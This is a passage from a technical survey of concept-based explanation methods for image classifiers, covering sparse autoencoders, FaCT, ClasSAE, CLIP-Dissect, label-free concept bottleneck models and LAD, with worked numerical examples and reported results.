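Twenty people looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept vector and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each person tried two of the five methods. They identified all five shapes from ConceptSHAP's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. The comparison favours ConceptSHAP because k-means and principal component analysis never use the answers, so they can't be used to determine which shapes matter.

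The researchers also explained an Inception-V3 network that recognised 50 animals with 90% accuracy. They started with 70 concept vectors and removed near-duplicates, which left 53, about one per class. One concept responded to grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which often appear on grassland in the photographs. Another responded to an oval head with large, round, black eyes and was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Bobcats shared a more angular type of head with lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas.

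A developer who suspects that the network relies on backgrounds can look up the concept "grass" once and see which classes it affects. But 53 concepts can't describe 50 animals in much detail. FACE, by comparison, used 25 concepts for each class.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders make much larger dictionaries practical. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) counts them among the most widely used methods for extracting concepts. A typical one processes each embedding h as follows:

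1. **Encoder:** multiply h by a matrix of learned weights, add a learned constant to each result, and set negative results to zero. This gives one coefficient per concept.
2. **Top-k rule:** keep the k largest coefficients and set the others to zero.
3. **Decoder:** multiply each remaining coefficient by its concept vector and add up the results. The sum ĥ is the rebuilt embedding, and the concept vectors are the dictionary.

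Training adjusts the encoder's weights and the concept vectors to reduce the reconstruction loss |h − ĥ|², averaged over all embeddings. The dictionary usually has more vectors than the embedding has dimensions, so perfect reconstruction would be easy if every concept could be active at once. The top-k rule prevents this by limiting how many concepts can be active together.

Here is a small example with embeddings of three numbers, four concepts and k = 2. The embedding is h = (3, 1, 2).

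| Concept | Concept vector | Encoder's output | After the top-k rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| grass | (0, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| wheels | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| yellow or orange | (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rebuilt embedding is 2×(1, 0, 1) + 0.9×(1, 1, 0) = (2.9, 0.9, 2), and the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.02. This calculation uses no classes or concept names, so training needs neither class labels nor concept labels. A person would add the names in the table afterwards.

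Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that autoencoders are easier to scale than k-means or matrix factorisation because they can learn from small batches. They trained one on the embeddings of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained without labels. Each pass through ImageNet included more than 250 million patches.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to a smaller classifier that recognises 70 aircraft families with 92% accuracy. The network computes 49 embeddings per photograph, each with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder learned 8,192 concepts from them. The autoencoder used a penalty on the average size of the coefficients instead of a top-k rule. Its reconstructions kept 99.8% of the variance in the embeddings.

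Some concepts covered many aircraft families. For one of them, the patches with the highest coefficients mainly showed flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. The Airbus A330 was the most frequent family among these patches, at 36%. Other concepts were specific to one family, such as a rear landing gear concept that responded only to the Boeing 737. A joint dictionary can therefore contain both shared concepts and concepts for a single class. However, several concepts had mixed meanings. The Boeing 737 concept also responded to engines, and the fairing concept also responded to various parts of the fuselage.

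### Explaining a class after training

The autoencoder doesn't link concepts to classes, so linking them takes a separate calculation. For the tiger class, one runs the probe dataset through the classifier, collects the images that it predicts as tigers, and averages each concept's contribution to the tiger logit over these images. If the concepts come from patches, one first needs a coefficient for the whole image, which Choi and Lim get by averaging the coefficients of all its patches.

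This example uses the importances from the four-class table in the first section and three photographs that the network predicts as tigers. The coefficients for the three photographs are 2, 3 and 1 for striped, 1, 2 and 3 for yellow or orange, and 1, 1 and 1 for four legs, so the averages are 2, 2 and 1.

| Concept | Average coefficient | Contribution to tiger | Contribution to zebra | Difference |
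|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 2 | 2×2 = 4 | 2×3 = 6 | −2 |
| four legs | 1 | 1×2 = 2 | 1×2 = 2 | 0 |
| wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yellow or orange | 2 | 2×2 = 4 | 2×(−2) = −4 | 8 |
| Total | | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The colour tips the result towards tiger, as it did for the single tiger photograph in the first section. Both columns use the same concepts and coefficients, so one can be subtracted from the other without first matching concepts between classes. The procedure also needs no human labels. With real embeddings, another row would give the contribution of the part of the embedding that the dictionary doesn't capture.

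An average can hide differences within a class. If half of the photographs predicted as "taxi" show yellow cabs and half show black ones, the average corresponds to a moderately yellow taxi, which none of the photographs show.

### FaCT: contributions that add up to the logit

The table works because f is linear. If the autoencoder sits at an earlier layer, the contributions are usually only estimates, and the part of the embedding that the dictionary doesn't capture can also affect the logits. *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces; Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) solves both problems by changing the network. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the rebuilt embedding to the later ones, so the prediction can't depend on anything outside the dictionary.

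To get exact contributions, FaCT uses B-cos layers instead of ordinary ones. A B-cos layer has no constants and multiplies each weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input, so inputs that point in the same direction as the weights have more effect. For example, if the weights are (1, 0), the input is (3, 4) and the power is 1, the weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. An ordinary weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output for this input, because 0.6×3 + 0×4 = 1.8.

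For any given image, each layer is therefore equivalent to a plain weighted sum, and so is a whole series of layers. The equivalent weights differ from image to image. FaCT multiplies them by the coefficients of each concept and adds up the results over all positions in the image:

logit of class c = contribution of concept 1 to c + … + contribution of concept K to c

This equation is exact at any layer. FaCT's autoencoder has no constants either, because they would add to the logit without belonging to any concept. The same calculation works from a concept back to the pixels, which gives each concept a heatmap whose values add up to its coefficient. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow in an early layer supplied 4.3% of the school bus logit. FaCT can also measure how much one concept contributes to a later one, and a concept for curves supplied 2.9% of a later concept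 for wheels.

The researchers took B-cos versions of three networks already trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) and trained only the autoencoders. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with 16 or 32 active at each position in most versions. Adding the autoencoders reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. To use FaCT, a hospital would first have to replace its existing ResNet with a B-cos network.

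Although the sum is exact, removing a concept may not lower the logit by that concept's contribution, because the equivalent weights would also change. The researchers therefore deleted concepts in order of contribution, for eight images from each of 50 classes. Both the top logit and the network's accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or Sobol indices.

In early layers, accuracy collapsed after the researchers deleted just a few concepts, all of which were active in every image. The researchers think these concepts represent the average embedding. Such a concept can contribute a lot to the zebra logit even though a reader learns nothing about zebras from it. When the researchers left these concepts in place, deleting the others in FaCT's order still reduced accuracy fastest.

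Thirty-eight volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as far more interpretable than single units of a B-cos network. Some concepts still got low ratings, and the study included no concepts from a per-class method.

### A basketball photograph classified as volleyball

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a misclassification to show what shared concepts add. Their DenseNet-121 version of FaCT, with 16,384 concepts at its last block, classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. Ordinary B-cos heatmaps for the basketball and volleyball logits showed which pixels mattered, but not why the network confused the two sports.

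The researchers calculated the contribution of every concept to both logits and selected six from the twelve largest for each class.

| Concept | Volleyball logit | Basketball logit |
|---|---|---|
| ball | contributes | contributes |
| jerseys | contributes | contributes |
| person in a sports shirt | contributes | contributes |
| limbs | contributes | contributes |
| a concept exclusive to volleyball | contributes | – |
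| a concept exclusive to basketball | – | contributes |

The four shared concepts explain why both classes had high logits, and the pictures that most strongly activated "jerseys" came from both sports. But they don't by themselves explain why volleyball's logit was higher. Explaining that requires subtracting each concept's contribution to basketball from its contribution to volleyball, as in the tiger and zebra table. A shared concept that adds 5 to volleyball and 3 to basketball favours volleyball as much as an exclusive concept that adds 2 to volleyball alone. Subtracting the published percentages would not give this difference, because they are shares of each logit's positive contributions.

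The two exclusive concepts are also less informative than one might hope. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect to match concepts to English words, and it matched these two to "volleyball" and "basketball", so a developer would still have to study the example pictures to learn whether the volleyball concept responds to a net, a pose or something else.

For comparison, the researchers explained the same photograph with CRAFT on a ResNet-50. CRAFT's concepts were easy to interpret, but each class had its own "floor" concept, and nothing linked the two. This single, hand-picked example illustrates the advantage of a joint dictionary but does not show how often one helps.

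Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured how widely classes share FaCT's concepts, using the entropy of each concept's activity over the 1,000 classes. Entropy is 0 for a concept active in one class and about 6.9 for one equally active in all. Even the last blocks contained both narrow concepts, such as a fox's head active in only two classes, and widely shared ones, such as fur and white shirts. In the DenseNet, an earlier block had a larger proportion of widely shared concepts.

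### Different runs, different concepts

Two runs of the same autoencoder on the same images can produce different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this by changing only the random starting values. They paired each concept vector from one run with one from another so that the average cosine within pairs was as high as possible. A result of 1 would mean that both runs found the same concepts. These are their results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2:

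| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a top-k rule | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on coefficients | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF, a variant of matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, the researchers take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts return in another run and the other half are new. The same average could arise if every concept returned in a rather different form. In one example, the second most important concept for rabbits had no close counterpart in another run; its best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

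Zebras and tigers can be compared consistently within one run because both classes use the same vectors. But another run might divide the difference between them into other concepts, so a developer shouldn't treat one dictionary as the definitive list of what the network uses. FaCT has the same problem to some degree, with stabilities of 0.76 and 0.70 at two layers of its DenseNet for autoencoders with different values of k.

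Archetypal SAE makes the runs more alike by restricting where the concept vectors can lie. An ordinary autoencoder can place a vector anywhere, even where there are no embeddings. Archetypal SAE requires each vector to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For example, from the embeddings (2, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 3), it could form 0.5×(2, 0, 2) + 0.5×(0, 3, 3) = (1, 1.5, 2.5), but not (−1, 5, 0).

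Averaging over hundreds of millions of embeddings would take too much computation, so the researchers first reduced them to 32,000 centres with k-means. The relaxed version in the table lets each vector move slightly away from the weighted average, which restores reconstruction quality.

Part of the relaxed version's gain in stability may come from the vectors in its dictionary pointing partly in the same direction, which gives them a fairly high cosine even if they stand for different concepts. Stable rank is low when many vectors share a direction, and the researchers report a stable rank of 5.9 for the relaxed version's dictionary and 141.6 for the top-k autoencoder's. A single direction therefore accounts for about a sixth of the vectors' total squared length in the relaxed version, compared with less than a hundredth in the top-k autoencoder.

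Archetypal SAE also did better in two tests that don't depend on comparing runs. In one, the researchers made collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20 and checked whether each object got its own concept. A single concept correctly indicated whether an object was present in about 95% of cases, compared with 80% to 83% for ordinary autoencoders. With 20 objects, answering "absent" every time would be right 80% of the time.

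The other test measured the similarity between each class's weights in the last layer and the closest concept vector. For a ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.62 with the relaxed version and at most 0.33 with a top-k autoencoder. Vectors close to these weights matter to the classifier, but one that closely matched the zebra weights would amount to a concept called "zebra" and would not help anyone see what zebras share with tigers.

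### Rare classes and concepts without a class

The reconstruction loss is an average over all images, so a rare class has little influence on it. Suppose a hospital has 9,900 photographs of harmless moles and 100 of melanomas. If both kinds are equally hard to reconstruct, melanomas account for 1% of the loss, and describing moles in finer detail reduces the loss more. The concepts that identify melanomas may then be missing or merged with others. ImageNet has similar numbers of photographs for most classes, so results such as FaCT's don't show how serious this problem is. Training on equal numbers of images from each predicted class might help, but a very rare class would still have few distinct images. A per-class dictionary for melanomas uses all its vectors for them, but it must still learn them from the same 100 photographs.

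Other concepts belong to no class. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2. Hundreds were active only in the encoder's register tokens, extra embeddings that don't correspond to any image patch. These concepts represented properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

The researchers typically found two dominant concepts for each ImageNet class. One responded to the object, such as a rabbit, and the other to everything around it, but only if the object was in the picture. A heatmap of this second concept would highlight the grass around a rabbit, so a reader might conclude that the classifier relies on grass, although the concept depends on the rabbit. To establish what a concept means, one therefore has to look at where it is active and also test whether it disappears when the image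 is changed, for instance by removing the rabbit.

### ClasSAE: class labels during training

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *ClasSAE* that an autoencoder trained without labels may split a concept across several vectors, mix it with others or miss it. Their method uses class labels to guide the dictionary and needs no concept labels.

Alongside the autoencoder, ClasSAE learns a table with a row for each concept and a column for each class. An entry near 1 means that the concept belongs to the class. The entries must sum to 40 times the number of concepts, so a concept can belong to 40 classes on average, though the number may range from one to hundreds.

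For each photograph, ClasSAE calculates the share of active concepts that belong to each class. If eight concepts are active, and six belong to zebras and four to tigers, the shares are 0.75 and 0.5. Training reduces the reconstruction loss and raises the share of the correct class above the others. It does this by changing the table and which concepts the encoder activates.

The experiments used 16,384 concepts and ImageNet embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images with text. In most versions, each image activated about 380 of the concepts. The researchers classified an image by choosing the class with the largest share. For autoencoders trained without class labels, they built the table after training.

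| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concepts ever active | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, without class labels | 97.3% | 71% | 0.2% |
| Standard, without class labels | 89.9% | 67% | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 100% | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 100% | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE with shuffled labels | 97.7% | 52% | 0.1% |

BatchTopK applies the top-k rule across a batch of images instead of to each image, and ClasSAE activates concepts the same way. Using class labels lowered the variance explained from 97.3% to 93.4% but left no concept unused. With shuffled labels, the reconstruction was as good as without labels, so the drop comes from the class information in the labels.

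The gain in accuracy is less clear. A standard autoencoder with a table built afterwards did slightly better than the basic version of ClasSAE. BatchTopK scored 0.2%, probably more because of this way of classifying than because of its concepts, since the similar TopK autoencoder reached 61%.

The class labels made the table more reliable. Stępień and colleagues compared each table with one they calculated from new images. The average cosine similarity between matching rows was 0.82 for ClasSAE, 0.56 for the standard autoencoder and 0.41 for BatchTopK.

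ClasSAE spreads each class over many concepts, which makes it harder to read. The researchers deleted the concepts most tied to a class and scored how well this removed the class without affecting others. When they deleted 20 concepts per class, ClasSAE Hard scored 0.06 and BatchTopK scored 0.45. When they deleted 600, ClasSAE Hard scored 0.52 and BatchTopK scored 0.05. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study mostly wanted no more than 32 concepts, and a list that short would miss most of what ClasSAE uses to represent a class.

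The table also shows which concepts occur with a class, but not how much they add to a classifier's logit. Training rewards concepts for identifying the labelled class, so some may come to detect the whole animal, much as bottleneck models trained on class-level concept labels learned to recognise a bird's species. The researchers' theory predicts that rarely active concepts could lose their classes. The researchers did not see this happen and are unsure why.

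### Several prototypes for one class

Class information can also be added after the concepts are fixed. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) describes each class by one or more prototypes, which are typical patterns of concept contributions. It uses the network's own units as concepts, so all classes share them and no dictionary is needed. However, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The same procedure would work with the concepts of a sparse autoencoder.

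For every training image of a class, the method calculates how much each concept contributed to the class's logit. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these contributions, which groups similar images and describes each group by its average, called a prototype, and its spread. With one group, the prototype is the average over the whole class. Using more groups could give yellow and black taxis separate prototypes.

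Dreyer and colleagues tested whether prototypes can distinguish related classes, such as eight kinds of cats. They assigned each new image to the prototype that fitted it best. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Prototypes built from the units' contributions to the logit gave the correct class for 56% to 71% of images, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 42% for prototypes built from the units' activity alone.

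Since all prototypes list the same concepts, one can compare two classes directly. The prototypes of the brambling and the robin, two birds with orange-brown plumage, had a cosine similarity of 0.8. A grey and white spotted texture was evidence for the brambling, and a combination of brown, white and black patches for the robin. One can also subtract a class's prototype from the contributions in a single photograph. In one photograph of a flamingo, this showed that the network relied more on water and less on the colour red than usual.

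The network had learned to use blur as evidence for several classes, such as ties and milk cans, whose training photographs often had a low resolution. It therefore classified a blurred picture from another dataset as a Windsor tie. A developer who discarded every concept without an obvious class would have missed this fault, because blur belongs to no particular class.

More prototypes reveal more detail, but they vary more between different subsets of the images, and the user has to choose how many to use. Estimates of each group's spread are also unreliable when there are few images, so rare classes are a problem here too. For the class "carton", the most relevant concept in the prototype was a Chinese watermark that appeared on many of the training photographs. When the researchers allowed more prototypes, one of them represented cartons with cats inside, and the network had been using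 the cats as evidence for the carton.

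## Language and image models in place of human annotators, from 2021

Sparse autoencoders find concepts without labels but don't name them, while concept bottleneck models need names and labels from the start. Since 2021, researchers have increasingly obtained both from models already trained for other purposes. Most use CLIP, a vision-language model released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training on images and their captions made the embeddings of an image and a fitting phrase point in similar directions, so the cosine between them can measure how well the phrase fits the image. A zebra photograph might score 0.29 for "striped" and 0.18 for "wheels".

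Pretrained models can name concepts that another method has found, propose concepts and score images for them, or label images for concepts that come from the classifier itself.

### Naming units and dictionary entries

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) matches the units of a network to words, as Network Dissection does, but without concept masks. The user supplies a list of words and an unlabelled probe dataset. CLIP scores every image for every word, and the method records how strongly each unit responds to every image. Each unit then gets the word whose scores follow its activations most closely. Here is an example with invented numbers for one unit and four photographs:

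| | Zebra | Tiger | School bus | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's activation | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| CLIP score for "striped" | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CLIP score for "four legs" | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| CLIP score for "wheels" | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Both "striped" and "four legs" separate the animals from the vehicles, but only "striped" ranks the photographs in the same order as the unit. The method would therefore name the unit "striped".

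CLIP-Dissect gave some units in later layers more descriptive names, such as "graduating" and "nursery", than Network Dissection did. The CLIP-Dissect paper also reports that not every unit corresponds to a clear concept.

CLIP scores whole images, so a match doesn't show which part of the image the unit responds to. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, checked this with Broden's masks. For a ResNet-50, about 20% of the activation of CLIP-Dissect's matched units fell inside the masks for objects, and 6% inside the masks for parts. Low figures are partly unavoidable because activation maps are coarse and parts are small. Their own method, which combines many units for each concept, reached only 23% and 7%. They also found that the unit with the highest matching score is not always the best one for a concept, and that the best one varies from image to image.

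The concepts of a sparse autoencoder can get names in a similar way. In ConceptScope, Choi and Lim use GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. For each concept, GPT-4o receives the images with the highest coefficients, with the active regions marked, and writes a short description. These descriptions only help the reader. ConceptScope uses a separate calculation to decide whether a concept is part of what defines a class or belongs to its surroundings:

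- necessity = CLIP's score for the class name on the whole image, divided by its score after removing the concept's region;
- sufficiency = CLIP's score when only that region remains, divided by its score on the whole image.

ConceptScope averages a concept's necessity and sufficiency over the images of a class, and the mean of the two averages is the concept's alignment with the class. Suppose CLIP scores a turtle photograph 0.30, the same photograph without the shell 0.20, and the shell alone 0.27. The shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, so its alignment is 1.2. If removing the beach leaves the score unchanged and the beach alone scores 0.15, the beach's necessity is 1, its sufficiency 0.5 and its alignment 0.75. Concepts whose alignment is well above the class's average count as targets. The rest are context, and those that are unusually strong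 in the class's images count as possible biases. These labels depend on CLIP's scores, so they may not match the concepts another classifier uses.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models, a method from 2023, use pretrained models to choose concepts as well as to score them:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class name, and the lists form one set of concepts.
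2. CLIP scores every training image for every concept.
3. A new layer learns to reproduce these scores from the embeddings of an existing image network.
4. A linear classifier learns to predict the class from the layer's outputs, using as few concepts as possible for each class.

Nobody has to label concepts, but the first step needs class names and the last step needs class labels. The language model lists concepts for each class separately, but the finished classifier uses one set of concepts for all classes, so a user can compare the weights of "striped" for zebras and tigers.

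The language model isn't given the images when it writes its lists. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that lists for a collection of skin lesion photographs often included things that photographs can't show, such as "warm to the touch", or that these photographs don't contain, such as "medical report". CLIP still returns a number for such phrases, so the method can train a concept predictor for them without raising an error.

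VLG-CBM (2024) replaces CLIP's scores with an object detector that takes a phrase and draws a box around anything matching it. To save work, it looks for each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed that concept.

### Concepts taken from a network and labelled afterwards

A language model may propose concepts that the network can't detect. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead find the concepts first and name them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of a large, general collection of unlabelled photographs. Each concept vector lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so the method names the concept by choosing the word with the closest embedding from the 20,000 most common English words. The named concepts then become the bottleneck, and only the final linear classifier needs class labels.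 They used the same bottleneck for ImageNet, scenes and two collections of small images.

How well a name fits a concept depends on how close the nearest available word is. In a user study, Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated each concept. People found these concepts more consistent than single units of CLIP named by CLIP-Dissect. However, the further a concept vector was from its word, the less consistent its images seemed, so a low cosine similarity between the two can flag doubtful names.

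Discover-then-Name works only with CLIP, because other networks have no matching text encoder. De Santis and colleagues apply the idea to any image classifier with M-CBM. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's embeddings and discard concepts that are almost never active. For each remaining concept, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it and ten that don't, five of which are chosen to look similar to the first ten. It then writes a name for the concept, which must not be the name of a class.

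In M-CBM, this name may be wrong, so GPT-4.1 also labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. It sees the images in grids of 25, with the most strongly activating images as a reference. A new layer learns the concepts from these labels, and a linear classifier learns the classes. Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and labelling about $0.14. The total for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts is about $420, which covers some 2.6 million image-level concept labels.

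The comparison with other bottleneck models limits the number of concepts in each explanation. De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the contributions to a logit, ignoring their signs. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three cover 96%, so the count is three. These are the accuracies when the average count is five:

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
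|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-Free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, best version per dataset | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| VLG-CBM, searching all images for each concept | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Discover-then-Name is at a disadvantage here because it uses CLIP instead of a network trained for the task. VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because searching all the images would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

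M-CBM's concepts come from the original network, but M-CBM is still a new classifier. If GPT-4.1 misnames a concept, the new layer learns what the name describes rather than what the network detected. For one class of skin lesion, some names referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting emphasised the skin around the mole. On new CUB images, M-CBM's concept predictions agreed with GPT-4.1's labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But GPT-4.1 also produced the training labels, so this score measures how consistently M-CBM reproduces GPT-4.1's labels, not whether those labels are correct.

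### LAD: a decomposition tied to phrases

LAD (Language-Anchored Decomposition) adds names to the matrix factorisation used in ICE and CRAFT without replacing the classifier. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 25 phrases of two or three words for each class from the class name. CLIP then scores each phrase against the whole image 49 times, each time with a small red circle drawn at a different position to direct CLIP there.

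Ordinary factorisation looks for both matrices in A ≈ UW. LAD replaces the coefficients U with the CLIP scores S and keeps them fixed, so it has to find only the concept vectors in W:

A ≈ SW, with no negative numbers in W

For example, take three of the zebra patches from the earlier factorisation, with invented CLIP scores for "striped hide" and "tall grass":

| Patch | Embedding | "striped hide" | "tall grass" |
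|---|---|---|---|
| flank | (2, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| meadow | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| legs in tall grass | (1, 2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best-fitting vectors are about (2, 0.17, 2.17) for "striped hide" and (0, 3.17, 3.17) for "tall grass". They don't reproduce the embeddings exactly, because the scores are fixed and only the vectors can change.

To explain an image, LAD keeps the vectors and recalculates the coefficients from the network's embeddings, without CLIP. The legs now get 0.5 for "striped hide" and 0.61 for "tall grass". Akash and colleagues consider this step a safeguard because the embeddings can override CLIP's scores. For the same reason, a vector may respond to something other than its phrase in new images.

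They compared LAD with the earlier methods on a ResNet-34 for 500 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 for 364 kinds of scene, and a network that recognises eye diseases in photographs of the retina. Besides the deletion score, they report an insertion score, which is high if adding the most important concepts quickly restores the prediction.

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ImageNet | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.973 |
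| Insertion, scenes | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.925 | 0.972 |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.545 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.902 |
| Deletion, scenes | 0.631 | 0.828 | 0.919 | 0.880 |
| Deletion, retina | 0.455 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.954 |

LAD had the best insertion scores on ImageNet and scenes, while all four methods scored 0.98 on retinal images. FACE was better at deletion except on retinal images, where signs of disease occupy small areas that phrases such as "bright exudate flecks" describe well. Doubling LAD's phrases to 50 per class raised its deletion score on ImageNet to 0.953, but gave people twice as many phrases to read.

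When Akash and colleagues let the program learn the coefficients instead of fixing them to CLIP's scores, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language leads the method to directions that matter to the classifier. However, CRAFT and FACE also found such directions without language, scoring 0.808 and 0.939. The scores don't measure whether the names fit the concepts, since shuffling the 25 phrases after training would leave the vectors and all the scores unchanged. The evidence for the names comes from examples such as "maple neck", which marked the guitar's neck in several photographs, while FACE's main concept moved between parts.

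LAD analyses one class at a time, but its phrases make it easier to match concepts between classes. If the lists for cats and foxes both contain "pointy ears", a reader can compare the two entries. The entries are still separate vectors fitted to different photographs, and the language model might describe the same feature as "triangular ears" for one of the classes.

### Generated and cut-out pictures for TCAV

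TCAV users need a few dozen pictures of each concept, which a text-to-image model could produce from a phrase. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues tested this in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026), using 41 concepts such as "striped", "leather" and "steeple". They collected 3,860 real pictures and generated 200 per concept with each of Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1.

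For four image classifiers, the researchers computed one concept vector from the real pictures and one from the generated ones. Each vector was the average embedding of the concept pictures minus that of other pictures. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. The similarity varied widely between concepts. Depending on the generator, it was 0.73 to 0.84 for "steeple" but only 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron".

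These vectors are much more alike than the ones Ramaswamy and colleagues got from two collections of real photographs, but the figures aren't directly comparable because those earlier vectors came from linear classifiers. Astolfi and colleagues compared real pictures only with others from the same source. Part of the gap they found may therefore come from changing the source, which could also produce a gap between two sets of real photographs.

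The generated pictures were too uniform. When the researchers split a set of pictures in half and computed a vector from each half, the two vectors agreed more closely for generated pictures than for real ones, whatever the number of pictures. A user who checked only whether the results were stable would therefore trust the generated pictures more, although they cover less of the concept's real variety.

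The researchers also compared concept importance between real and generated pictures, using Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that measures the size of a concept's effect. The average absolute difference was about 0.04. For comparison, when GPT-Image-1 edited photographs to remove a concept, such as the grass under a golf ball, the concept's importance fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real pictures, but only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. Generated pictures may suffice for a first look at a concept, but these results give little reason to trust small differences in importance.

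*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) takes its example pictures from real photographs instead of using artificial ones. A language model lists features for each class, and a text-prompted segmentation model outlines them in photographs of that class. ConEx keeps the features that it finds often enough and that cover enough of the object, then computes concept vectors from the outlined regions. However, the user can no longer choose the concepts freely, and the vectors depend on how accurately the segmentation model matches the phrases to image regions.

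### Which labels have gone and which have moved

None of these methods needs people to label concepts in the images it analyses. All still use information that came from people, and several need class names or class labels.

| Method | Source of the concept labels or names | What the user still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP | a list of words |
| ConceptScope | GPT-4o for names | class names and class labels |
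| Label-Free CBM | a language model and CLIP | class names and class labels |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP | a list of words, and class labels for the last step |
| M-CBM | GPT-4.1 | class labels |
| LAD | a language model and CLIP | class names and images sorted by class |
| Generated concept images | a text-to-image model | the names of the concepts |
| ConEx | a language model and a segmentation model | class names and images sorted by class |

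Discover-then-Name and M-CBM discover concepts from the network and the images without labels, and use the pretrained model only to describe them. In Label-Free CBM, LAD and ConEx, the class name determines which concepts are available. When a language model lists stripes as a feature of zebras, the result resembles a class-level concept label, except that CLIP or the segmentation model then checks each image. This works when the class name is informative, but a factory that calls its classes "defect 7" and "defect 12" would have to describe them first.

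CLIP learned to recognise concepts such as stripes from captions that people wrote for other purposes. Its scores may be poor for features that captions seldom mention, which may include subtle signs of disease. Akash and colleagues therefore used a medical version of CLIP for the retinal photographs. Using CLIP saves annotation work, but there are no annotators to ask what a label means, so the machine-made labels need separate tests.

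### Deleting the part that a concept names

If a model's score for "black beak" depends on the beak, the score should drop when the beak is removed. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) drew boxes around the relevant parts in a sample of images, set the pixels inside to zero, and measured how much of the concept score remained. They tested Label-Free CBM, VLG-CBM and their own model, LCBM, which uses CLIP's scores for separate image patches to learn which part of an image each concept should depend on.

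| Share of the concept score that remained | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet animals | Skin conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Free CBM | 87% | 94% | 81% |
| VLG-CBM | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| LCBM | 79% | 88% | 66% |

These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Jeon and colleagues first converted the scores with the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. If a raw score falls 40%, from 2 to 1.2, the converted score falls from 0.88 to 0.77, keeping 87% of its value.

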